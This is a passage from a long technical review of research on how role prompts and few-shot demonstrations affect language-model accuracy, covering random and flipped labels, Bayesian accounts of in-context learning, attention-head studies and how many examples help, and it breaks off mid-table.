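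### Following instructions at the expense of recall

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that a role strengthens behaviour learned in instruction tuning, such as keeping to a tone or format, but interferes with the recall of facts learned in pretraining. A role could therefore make even a knowledgeable model less accurate, especially if its developers had trained it heavily to follow system prompts.

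The researchers used 12 roles in three lengths, from about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician.") to about 150. They put the role in the system message, followed it with five demonstrations, and scored answers by the probabilities of the answer letters. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose baseline in the paper's main results is 71.7%.

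The main results give accuracy without and with a role for each of MMLU's broad fields:

| Model | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3 → 68.3 | 63.6 → 63.6 | 82.7 → 78.1 | 76.4 → 70.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.9 → 48.4 | 54.6 → 54.4 | 69.5 → 66.3 | 67.1 → 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9 → 45.1 | 65.1 → 50.6 | 77.3 → 21.8 | 74.2 → 68.0 |

Only STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and the humanities had a matching expert role, so the researchers used a generic "helpful assistant" role for the other two fields. In this table, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only with the generic role, although the paper's text describes losses in all four fields. The model's STEM average across all 12 roles was only 57.9%, so the role's field made a large difference, much as Zhuang and colleagues would predict.

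Mistral and Llama lost accuracy even when the role was an expert in the question's subject. Llama scored 21.8% in the social sciences, below the 25% expected from guessing. Losing access to facts would only bring a model down to 25%, so the role may have pushed Llama towards particular answer letters. Part of Llama's loss may also come from replacing its default system prompt, since an empty system message alone lowered its average from 68.4% to 64.0%.

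The claim about tuning depends on how the researchers ranked the models, from Mistral, which has no default system prompt, to Llama, which they consider the most optimized for system prompts. The average MMLU losses follow that order, at 1.4 points for Mistral, 2.7 for Qwen and 22.1 for Llama. However, the researchers ranked the models by their own judgement, without an independent measure of tuning, and the largest loss depends on Llama's suspect scores.

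Hu and colleagues also tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Distillation trained these smaller models on R1's output, which was mostly reasoning, code and science. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that another model grades from 1 to 10, roles from any field tended to raise their scores in reasoning, coding and STEM. The average role raised the distilled Llama model's reasoning score from 5.35 to 6.24, and roles that matched the subject were hardly better than random ones. The researchers suggest that any long context triggers the reasoning these models learned from R1. Each category has only 10 questions, so the individual scores are imprecise.

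Yet both distilled models lost accuracy on MMLU. With the STEM expert role, the distilled Qwen model fell from 55.7% to 36.0% on STEM questions. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers on MT-Bench, but not when MMLU is scored by letter probabilities. This difference in test format may explain some of the apparent conflict between reasoning and recall.

The researchers also seem to classify tasks flexibly. They treat zero-shot reasoning as an ability from pretraining, which roles should harm, but when roles raised MT-Bench's reasoning score, the researchers grouped that category with tasks that depend on formatting. Their safety results are better evidence that roles strengthen tuned behaviour. On 79 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, a long "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the shortest version.

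Moving the role between the system prompt and the user's message affected Llama but made little difference for Qwen or Mixtral, another open model. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving a list of rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's share by 8.7 points. The study tested rules rather than roles, but it also suggests that the effect of placement depends on the model.

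### Evidence on tuning and recall

Instruction tuning can reduce factual recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked base models and their tuned versions for the areas of 100 places. With the same fill-in-the-blank prompts, the base version of Gemma 3 27B got 88% right and the tuned version got 58%. The gap was 8 points for Gemma 2 27B, so the size of the loss depends on how developers tune a model.

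This supports Hu and colleagues' premise but not the mechanism they propose. If instruction-style prompts interfered with recall, the tuned model should have scored higher when completing plain text than in its chat format, but it scored 58% on plain text and 59% in the chat format. The loss of recall seems to be in the model's weights, which a role can't change.

Models respond to roles even before instruction tuning. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models, each a base model and a trained version of it, on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements. The base models already changed their answers with the persona. Training multiplied the average size of the change by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model, and affected some attributes much more than others. The results suggest that pretraining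 creates the response to roles and tuning adjusts it, though the questions didn't measure accuracy.

*More Than Just Style* (2026) offers better support for the idea that role text itself disturbs recall. Prompts describing a personality lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in all six conditions. Accuracy fell by 3.7 and 5.7 points for a 3B Llama model, about 2 for a 3B Qwen model, and 0.9 and 1.4 for a 7B Qwen model. Scores barely changed when the researchers trained the personalities into the models, which suggests that the added text caused the losses. Within Qwen, the larger model again lost less.

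### Could both explanations be right?

A role could bring out knowledge on some questions and disturb recall on others, and the change in score would be the net result. If the first effect grows with the model's knowledge and the second with its tuning and the role's length, a large model could gain while a small, heavily tuned one loses. Hu and colleagues' dense models all have 7 or 8 billion weights, a size at which Zhuang and colleagues found almost no gain either. But a combination of two opposing effects can explain almost any result unless someone measures them separately.

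The explanations do make different predictions for factual questions:

| Change | If understanding of the role decides | If disturbed recall decides |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the field at greater length | A weak model does better | The model does worse |
| Use a larger model with similar tuning | The gain grows | There is still no gain |
| Use an expert from another field | The model does worse than with a matching expert | The loss is about the same |
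| Use the base version | The gain remains if the knowledge does | The loss mostly disappears |

The two sets of results conflict on whether longer roles help. Longer roles helped Qwen3-4B in the seven selected subjects but hurt Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU as a whole. The roles also differed in content. Zhuang and colleagues' longer versions list topics in the field, while Hu and colleagues' often describe a way of working or explaining.

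*Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) reports that the role "scientist" generally scored higher than the vaguer "scientific person", especially on tasks with low baseline scores that required much domain knowledge. This supports the explanation that models gain from a role because they understand it. The evidence from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* is less clear. Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered all 18 results, but replacing it with "top" also lowered 16, though usually by less. The researchers had started from each model's best-scoring prompt, so almost any change was likely to look like a loss. GPT-4o-mini also scored 79.5% on AQuA in the role of a politician, slightly higher than in its best expert role.

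An experiment to decide between these explanations would use base and tuned versions of one model family in several sizes. Researchers would first measure what each model knows about a field without a role, by sampling many answers to each question as Khalil and Mourad did. They would separately measure how well it understands the role, for example by asking which questions an accountant should be able to answer. Then they would ask every question with a matching expert role, an expert role from another field, and neutral text of the same length, using short and long versions of each. Zhuang and colleagues' explanation would have strong support if gains rose with the measured understanding of the role in both base and tuned models. Hu and colleagues' explanation would have strong support if every role lowered recall in the tuned models but not in the base models.

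Steering could make it possible to test a role's effect without adding text to the prompt. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) finds the features associated with a role by comparing a model's internal activations on the same questions with and without the role, using five wordings of each role. Researchers could then activate those features while the model answers the plain question and see whether accuracy changes.

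## What does a model take from the examples in its prompt?

A role description contains no solved question. A demonstration does, and it can convey several things at once. Take a film review, "A dull two hours", followed by the label "negative". From a few examples like this, a model could pick up:

- the answer format, which is a single lower-case word
- the set of possible labels, "positive" and "negative"
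- the kind of input, short film reviews
- the task, which is to judge sentiment rather than, say, to guess the film's genre
- a new rule linking inputs to labels, if the labels follow one the model hasn't met before.

Of the five items, only a new rule depends entirely on which label goes with which review. An MMLU prompt contains hardly any such rule to learn, because the right answer to a question about transfer RNA does not determine the answer to one about mitochondria. If demonstrations raise a model's MMLU score, they probably do it through the other four items.

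### Demonstrations with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the pairing of inputs and labels matters. They gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each label with a random one from the same set. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, but tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. They ran each model with both a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable.

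Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most of the gain from demonstrations remained. The researchers then changed other parts of the demonstrations:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the task's inputs | A further loss of 3 to 16 points in most models |
| Random English words in place of the labels | A further loss of 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
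| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Scores close to those with no demonstrations, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of input. The models had already learned in pretraining that a phrase like "a dull two hours" goes with "negative".

Later experiments found that correct labels matter more than earlier results suggested. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reports that across 17 of the same datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels that were wrong. With two possible labels, random labelling gets about half of them wrong, so accuracy would fall by about 15 points. The loss per percentage point ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 points, the latter on a hate speech dataset. Where labels hardly mattered, the model was often barely better than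 guessing even with correct ones. Part of the disagreement with the earlier results also comes from the channel method, which is less sensitive to wrong labels.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. On all nine of their tasks, random labels lowered that probability for Llama 2 70B, the most capable model they tested. Accuracy sometimes barely changed, because the right label can lose probability and still be the most likely answer. They also found that the harm from random labels grew with the number of examples and the size of the model, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 examples and only one model above 20 billion parameters.

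### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain these results by separating two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and labels, without using the information about which goes with which, and then applying what the model learned in pretraining. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels from the pairs themselves. With ordinary demonstrations a model can do both, so the researchers varied the labels to tell them apart:

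| Labels | "A dull two hours" becomes | Ability that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "negative" | Both |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Task recognition |
| Abstract | "0" or "1", with one meaning throughout a prompt and a new draw for the next prompt | Task learning |

One study tested models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. Even the smallest models scored above guessing when the examples had random labels. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, did so by about 10 points after eight examples. But scores with random labels hardly rose with more examples or larger models. With abstract labels, small models did badly however many examples they had, while large models improved steadily as examples were added. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

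So Min and colleagues' result mostly reflects task recognition, which is nearly all that small models can do. But the abstract labels are a fairly easy test of learning, because a model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones only has to learn that "1" now means "positive". Pan and colleagues concede that this could be an advanced form of recognition.

In a harder test, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 models private messages between two of the researchers and asked which of the two had written each one. No model could have learned these people's styles in pretraining, yet all the Llama 2 models did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model something new, a possibility Brown and colleagues had left open in the GPT-3 paper.

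### Examples that contradict what the model knows

Researchers can test whether a model follows the examples or relies on pretraining by flipping the labels in the prompt. If positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", a model that follows the examples will score close to zero on correctly labelled test questions, while one that relies on pretraining will score as usual.

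Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models mostly kept their usual answers when the labels in the examples were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's larger text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels on most questions. Instruction tuning made Google's PaLM models less able to follow flipped labels. The base models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the tuned versions never dropped below chance. The tuned models were also better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so tuning had strengthened their ability to learn a task from examples, but had strengthened their existing associations more. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

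More recent small models also only partly follow examples that conflict with their training. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B eight demonstrations on each of eight tasks. Average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 79.3% with correct labels and fell to 52.8% with flipped ones. On film reviews it fell from 90.4% to 47.4%, so the model followed the flipped labels about half the time. The paper also reports that models "override" their training in 0% of cases, but any model would score 0% because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do.

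One task in that experiment asks whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose from 40.6% without examples to 78.4% with correctly labelled examples and 71.6% with flipped labels. If the model had learned the flipped rule, its accuracy would have fallen. Without examples, the model had probably favoured one answer too strongly, and examples of either kind corrected this.

### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

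*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces task recognition to pretraining. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. Biographies, for instance, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. When a prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins "Marie Curie was", the model makes the same kind of inference and predicts "Polish".

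In this account, a model's prediction is an average over the tasks that the prompt might be setting. For a test input $x$ and a possible answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The term $p(t \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability that the task is $t$, given everything in the prompt. The term $p(y \mid x, t)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ if the task is $t$, and it reflects what the model knows.

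Suppose a prompt contains messages to a shop, each labelled "yes" or "no". The labels could say whether a message is a complaint (task $A$) or whether it is urgent (task $B$), and at first the two tasks are equally likely. The prompt has three demonstrations, and each is four times likelier under $A$ than under $B$. If the examples are independent, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p(A \mid \text{prompt})}{p(B \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64.$$

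Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%.

Suppose the test message is a complaint that isn't urgent, and nothing in it indicates which task is meant. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 if the task is to spot complaints and 0.1 if it is to spot urgent messages. Without demonstrations, the probability of "yes" is the average of the two, 0.4, so the model wrongly answers "no". With demonstrations, the probability is 0.985 × 0.7 + 0.015 × 0.1, or about 0.69, so the model correctly answers "yes".

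The examples have made the model more certain which task to do, but they have not changed $p(y \mid x, t)$. A hundred more examples could not raise the probability of "yes" above 0.7. If the model were worse at spotting complaints and gave "yes" a probability of only 0.4 under task $A$, it would answer "no" however many examples it saw. The same formula would apply if $t$ were a field of knowledge rather than a task.

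This also explains why examples with random labels can help. Film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" suggest that the task is sentiment analysis, even when the labels are wrong.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, a predictor that infers the task from its prompt does as well as possible on that task. The proof requires, among other things, that the task appeared in pretraining and that each example provides more evidence than is lost to the unnatural jumps between examples, such as from "German" at the end of one to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next. They then trained small models on artificial documents. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but examples of a task absent from pretraining didn't help. In some settings, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, though adding more made up the loss. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar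 layout distracted the models, which may also explain why a single example lowered the accuracy of every version of GPT-3 on LAMBADA.

### Newer versions of the Bayesian account

Kossen and colleagues' authorship task does not fit a theory in which models can only select tasks they learned in pretraining. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) argues that models can also use demonstrations to retrieve tasks that are similar to pretraining tasks or composed from them.

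Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, add instructions to the theory. For a task that occurred in pretraining, they bound the error after $N$ demonstrations by

$$\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's departure from an ideal Bayesian predictor. The rate $\alpha$ depends on the rival task that is hardest to tell apart from the right one. An instruction in unfamiliar wording, such as the Indian English "revert" for "reply", affects only $\beta$, because the model has to interpret it just once. Evidence from the examples keeps growing and eventually outweighs it, provided the model stays close to the ideal predictor. If each example has its own unfamiliar instruction, the confusion can grow as well.

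*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a description as prior information and measures its value by how many demonstrations would reduce the error by the same amount. The test problem is to infer five hidden numbers from noisy examples. A very specific and fully reliable description was worth about 106 demonstrations. If one description in ten was about the wrong task, an equally specific one was worth only 4.7, because nothing in the prompt showed whether to trust it. After 100 demonstrations had shown this, its value rose to 83.5.

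Real language models made too little use of very specific descriptions when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal. These results don't apply to benchmark questions, but the principle suggests that "You are an expert in biology" usually does little partly because it is vague and adds almost nothing to an instruction that already states the task.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models are Bayesian. If a Bayesian predictor extends a series with examples it generated itself, its predictions shouldn't drift in any direction on average, because it has received no new information. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study that found such drift in language models and concluded that they are not Bayesian in general.

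### Why order, balance and choice matter

An exact Bayesian predictor would ignore the order of independent examples, because multiplying their likelihoods gives the same product in any order, but language models are sensitive to it. Two 2021 papers, *Calibrate Before Use* and *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, drew early attention to this. When Xie and colleagues tested their own small models on sets of four examples in all 24 possible orders, accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orders of the same set.

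*Calibrate Before Use* identified three biases, which Krishna Kumar lists as majority-label, recency and common-token bias. A model tends to choose the label that appears most often in the demonstrations, the label that appears last, or a word that was common in its training text. If four of the five solved questions in an MMLU prompt have the answer C, the model may favour C on every test question. The paper offsets these biases by adjusting the label probabilities. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that this adjustment generally raised accuracy and made wrong labels in the demonstrations less harmful.

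Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, try to reconcile these effects with the Bayesian account. They trace order sensitivity to positional encoding, the part of a model that represents each word's position. Averaging predictions over many orders removes some of the error, so they treat order effects as a measurable deviation from the Bayesian account rather than a refutation of it.

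The choice of examples matters because models also copy. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights. It checked whether a model had recognized a task by decoding the model's internal state at the labels. When the examples paired France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, "capital" became the top prediction in a middle layer, although the prompt did not contain the word.

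When a model recognized the task, one example brought most of the benefit and further ones added little. When it didn't, it tended to copy the label of the example most similar to the test question. If no example was similar, it often repeated the first example's label. Kossen and colleagues, by contrast, found a recency bias, in which examples placed closer to the test question had more influence. The favoured position evidently depends on the model and the task.

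In another test, the researchers put the test question itself, with a wrong label, among six examples. Accuracy was lower than when no example resembled the question. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in training. Examples that resemble the test question are therefore useful only if their labels are right.

### The parts of the model that read examples

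A model's attention heads carry information from earlier words in a prompt to later ones. Researchers long credited few-shot performance to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task as a whole, by disabling each kind in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights.

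Disabling function vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Disabling induction heads also reduced it, but only because some heads did both jobs. When the researchers spared those heads, models with more than a billion weights lost no more accuracy than when random heads were disabled. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards representing tasks.

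Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for Pan and colleagues' two abilities in models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3 8B, disabling the 3% of attention heads most involved in recognition reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the heads most involved in learning lowered accuracy by about 30% but left most answers valid, so the model could still identify the possible labels but was worse at choosing among them. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the example texts, which left no rule to learn, disabling the learning heads made almost no difference.

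They also recorded the output of the recognition heads on prompts with eight demonstrations and added it to the model's activations on prompts with none. This raised zero-shot accuracy to about the few-shot level, which is good evidence for elicitation. But "recognition" here means identifying the set of labels, which is narrower than Pan and colleagues' sense, and on classification tasks a model can't score at all unless it produces a valid label. When the task was to write short film reviews with a given sentiment, which has no fixed labels, adding the output of the learning heads helped more than adding that of the recognition heads.

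## When do examples raise accuracy, and when do they lower it?

If examples help mainly by showing which task is meant and what an answer should look like, they should help most when the prompt alone leaves either unclear. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this. Accuracy rose most in small models and in models labelling text by unfamiliar rules. But examples lowered accuracy in several models that had done well without them. Almost all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest ones.

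### Large gains from low scores

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, gave Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 four examples on each of five classification tasks. They asked for the label directly or with step-by-step reasoning first. Their main measure was macro-F1, which penalizes a model for overusing one label. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the model's uses of that label that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. The two combine into

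$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro-F1 is the average over all labels, here on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the changes in macro-F1 that came with four examples:

| Task | Labels | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, step by step | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | +7.8 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Question types | 6 | −3.5 | +10.0 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Film reviews | 2 | +0.9 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
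| Irony | 2 | +16.6 | +12.1 | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Sarcasm | 2 | +10.3 | +10.1 | +1.0 | +2.9 |

The large gains on irony and sarcasm started from very low scores. Without examples, Qwen3-8B labelled only 32.1% of the sarcasm items correctly. Random guessing between the two labels would do better, so the model had probably been choosing one of them far too often. Four examples raised its accuracy to 43.9%, still below chance, while asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples raised it to 58.6%. GPT-5.2 already labelled 85% of the irony items correctly and had less to gain.

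Examples lowered accuracy only on the question-type task, where the model has to say whether a question asks for a person, a place, a number and so on. Guo and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B overfitted to the examples. It may have neglected the labels it saw no examples of, since the task has six labels and four examples leave out at least two. But accuracy fell by only 3 points, or 15 of the 500 questions, which could also be chance.

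In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a small model also gained the most. The questions came from local and national rounds of the US chemistry olympiad, and each had an image and four options. Examples for the local questions came from the national exams, and vice versa. With four examples, Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 30.9% to 37.5% on the local questions, but its best score on the national ones was 32.6%, up from 30.5%. The 7B version rose from 36.8% to 40.1% on the local questions and fell slightly on the national ones. GPT-4.1-mini gained 2.4 points on one set and lost 1.7 on the other.

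Cui and colleagues attribute the difference between the sets to the national questions relying more on images, which more examples can't help a model read. They found the 3B model's local gain highly significant across five runs, but repeated runs measure only how much a model's answers vary on the same questions. The confidence interval for the 3B model's score without examples, which reflects the choice of questions, runs from 24.9% to 37.5%, so its gain on new exams could be quite different.

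### Examples that show where the lines are

Examples can also raise the accuracy of strong models when the task follows a convention they can't infer. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025), six models labelled what teachers said in mathematics lessons as one of six "talk moves", such as pressing for reasoning, or as "none". Repeating a student's words counts as "restating", while rephrasing them in academic language counts as "revoicing". The researchers took their examples from the coding manual that human annotators use to learn these distinctions.

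They measured agreement with expert annotators by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If a model agrees with the experts 80% of the time and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The models scored as follows on about 10,500 teacher utterances:

| Model | No examples | One per move | Three per move | All in the manual |
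|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The manual has between 3 and 13 examples per move. A single example helped most models very little, perhaps because one example can't show where a category ends. Even with every example in the prompt, Claude 4.5 Opus had a precision of only 0.56, so nearly half the moves it reported weren't there.

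GPT-5's kappa barely changed when examples were added, but its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.59, not much less than Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.51 to 0.59. F1 here appears to weight rare and common moves equally, while kappa depends more on the common ones. Vanacore and Kizilcec also report that the prompts with one and three examples per move left out the written definitions, which the other two prompts included, so part of the final increase may come from the definitions.

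### Should reasoning models get examples?

Developers disagree about whether examples help. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that examples consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1, and it advises users to describe the problem without them. Anthropic's current guide still recommends examples to improve accuracy. The classroom results are evidence against a general rule that examples hurt reasoning models, because both Gemini models reason before they answer and both improved with examples.

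*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for DeepSeek's advice. The researchers wrote commentaries on football penalty shootouts, in which each side takes five shots, and asked 14 models who had won. In some versions they changed the rules so that, for example, a side scored by missing the net, or the side with the lower score won. The questions require only counting to five. Each model answered 100 questions per version without examples and 100 with three solved examples.

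Average accuracy fell from 94.6% without examples to 81.8% with them. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a May 2025 release of R1, dropped from 100% in all seven versions to between 88% and 98%. The other reasoning model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra, dropped from 100% to between 94% and 100%.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the questions with examples came only from the harder half of the original questions, judged by how many models had got them right. This probably inflates the average loss. Question difficulty is a weaker explanation for R1's loss, because R1 had made no mistakes on either half.

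The strange rules don't explain much of the loss either. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points under ordinary football rules, compared with 14.6 in the version with the largest loss. Not every model did worse. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 78% to 98% when the lowest score won, and Qwen2.5-72B's stayed at 97% or above in every version. Albright and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this way of presenting examples.

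In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues, 2026), examples raised a reasoning model's accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The task was arithmetic in which addition comes before multiplication, so 2 × 3 + 4 equals 2 × 7, or 14.

The researchers either drew ten examples at random from expressions like those in the test, or chose them from the model's own mistakes. To do the latter, they gave the model practice expressions one at a time, and whenever it got one wrong, they added that expression to the prompt with a correct worked solution. In a variation, the practice expressions were all of the easiest kind. Here is the accuracy of deepseek-reasoner, which at the time was probably a version of R1:

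| Test expressions | No examples | Random | From mistakes | From mistakes on easy expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level of brackets | 95.5% | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Two levels, mostly short | 67.5% | 66.5% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| Two levels, medium | 55.0% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Two levels, mostly long | 36.0% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| Three levels | 31.5% | 35.5% | 32.0% | 47.0% |

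Each figure comes from one run on 200 expressions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The 15-point loss in the first row and the 25-point gain in the fourth are too large to be explained by the choice of test expressions, although a different random set of examples might have caused a smaller loss.

The layout of the examples also mattered. When the worked steps were on separate lines, random examples raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on all five sets, by 0.5 to 21 points. When the steps were in a bracketed list, examples made little difference or lowered its score.

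A reasoning model can gain a lot from examples if it has room to improve. When R1 already scored 100%, its score could only stay the same or fall. DeepSeek's advice is a sensible default for problems that a model solves well, but these results don't support it for tasks with a rule that the model keeps getting wrong.

### How many examples?

The best number of examples varies from none to well over a hundred, even though more examples give a model more evidence about the task and so should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it.

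Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested small numbers in July 2026. Five models sorted the same 200 news articles into four topics, with these macro-F1 scores:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
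| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

One example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 34 points. A model doesn't learn to recognize sports news from a single article, so Llama must already have been able to identify the topics and lacked only the format of the answer. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini weren't statistically significant.

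Dwivedi and Soni think that a few examples led Llama 3.3 70B to deliberate about them instead of naming the topic, and that more examples partly restored the short answers. A simpler explanation may be that the examples didn't cover every topic. With one, two or three examples, at least one of the four topics has none, as in the question-type task where Qwen3-8B's score fell. The 70B model did worst in this range and recovered somewhat at five and eight, when every topic could appear. But this can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3.1 8B did best with one or two examples.

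The Llama scores may also contain scoring errors. The researchers cut responses off at 20 tokens, but the response they print as typical of the 70B model is longer than that and names the topic only at the end. Their corrected code takes the first topic word it finds, which might not be the model's answer if the explanation was cut off.

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested larger numbers of examples in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, giving seven models up to 160. The models had to classify software requirements as functional (what the software does) or non-functional (how fast, secure or usable it is). For each test sentence, the researchers picked the examples that shared the most distinctive words with it.

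On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B were most accurate with about 5 to 20 examples, then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, got worse as soon as examples were added. When the task had 12 categories instead of two, the Llama and Gemma models declined steeply, while DeepSeek-V3 still gained noticeably between 120 and 160 examples.

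However, because the closest matches come first in this design, each added example makes the prompt longer and resembles the test sentence less than the ones before it. A decline after 20 examples could mean that the prompt has become too long or that the later examples are irrelevant.

Tang and colleagues also relabelled one dataset to match a newer industry standard. GPT-4o did much better with the new labels, and all the models reached their best scores with fewer examples. The researchers think the new categories are closer to what the models learned in training, which would leave less for examples to convey. But the relabelling also cut the categories from 12 to 9, and fewer categories need fewer examples anyway.

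The largest numbers come from Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, on six tasks with 200 questions each. Some prompts contained 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples. For others, a search system retrieved only the five examples most similar to the test question from a pool of 100, 200 or 300.

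| Task | No examples | 100 fixed | 200 fixed | 300 fixed | 5 retrieved from 300 |
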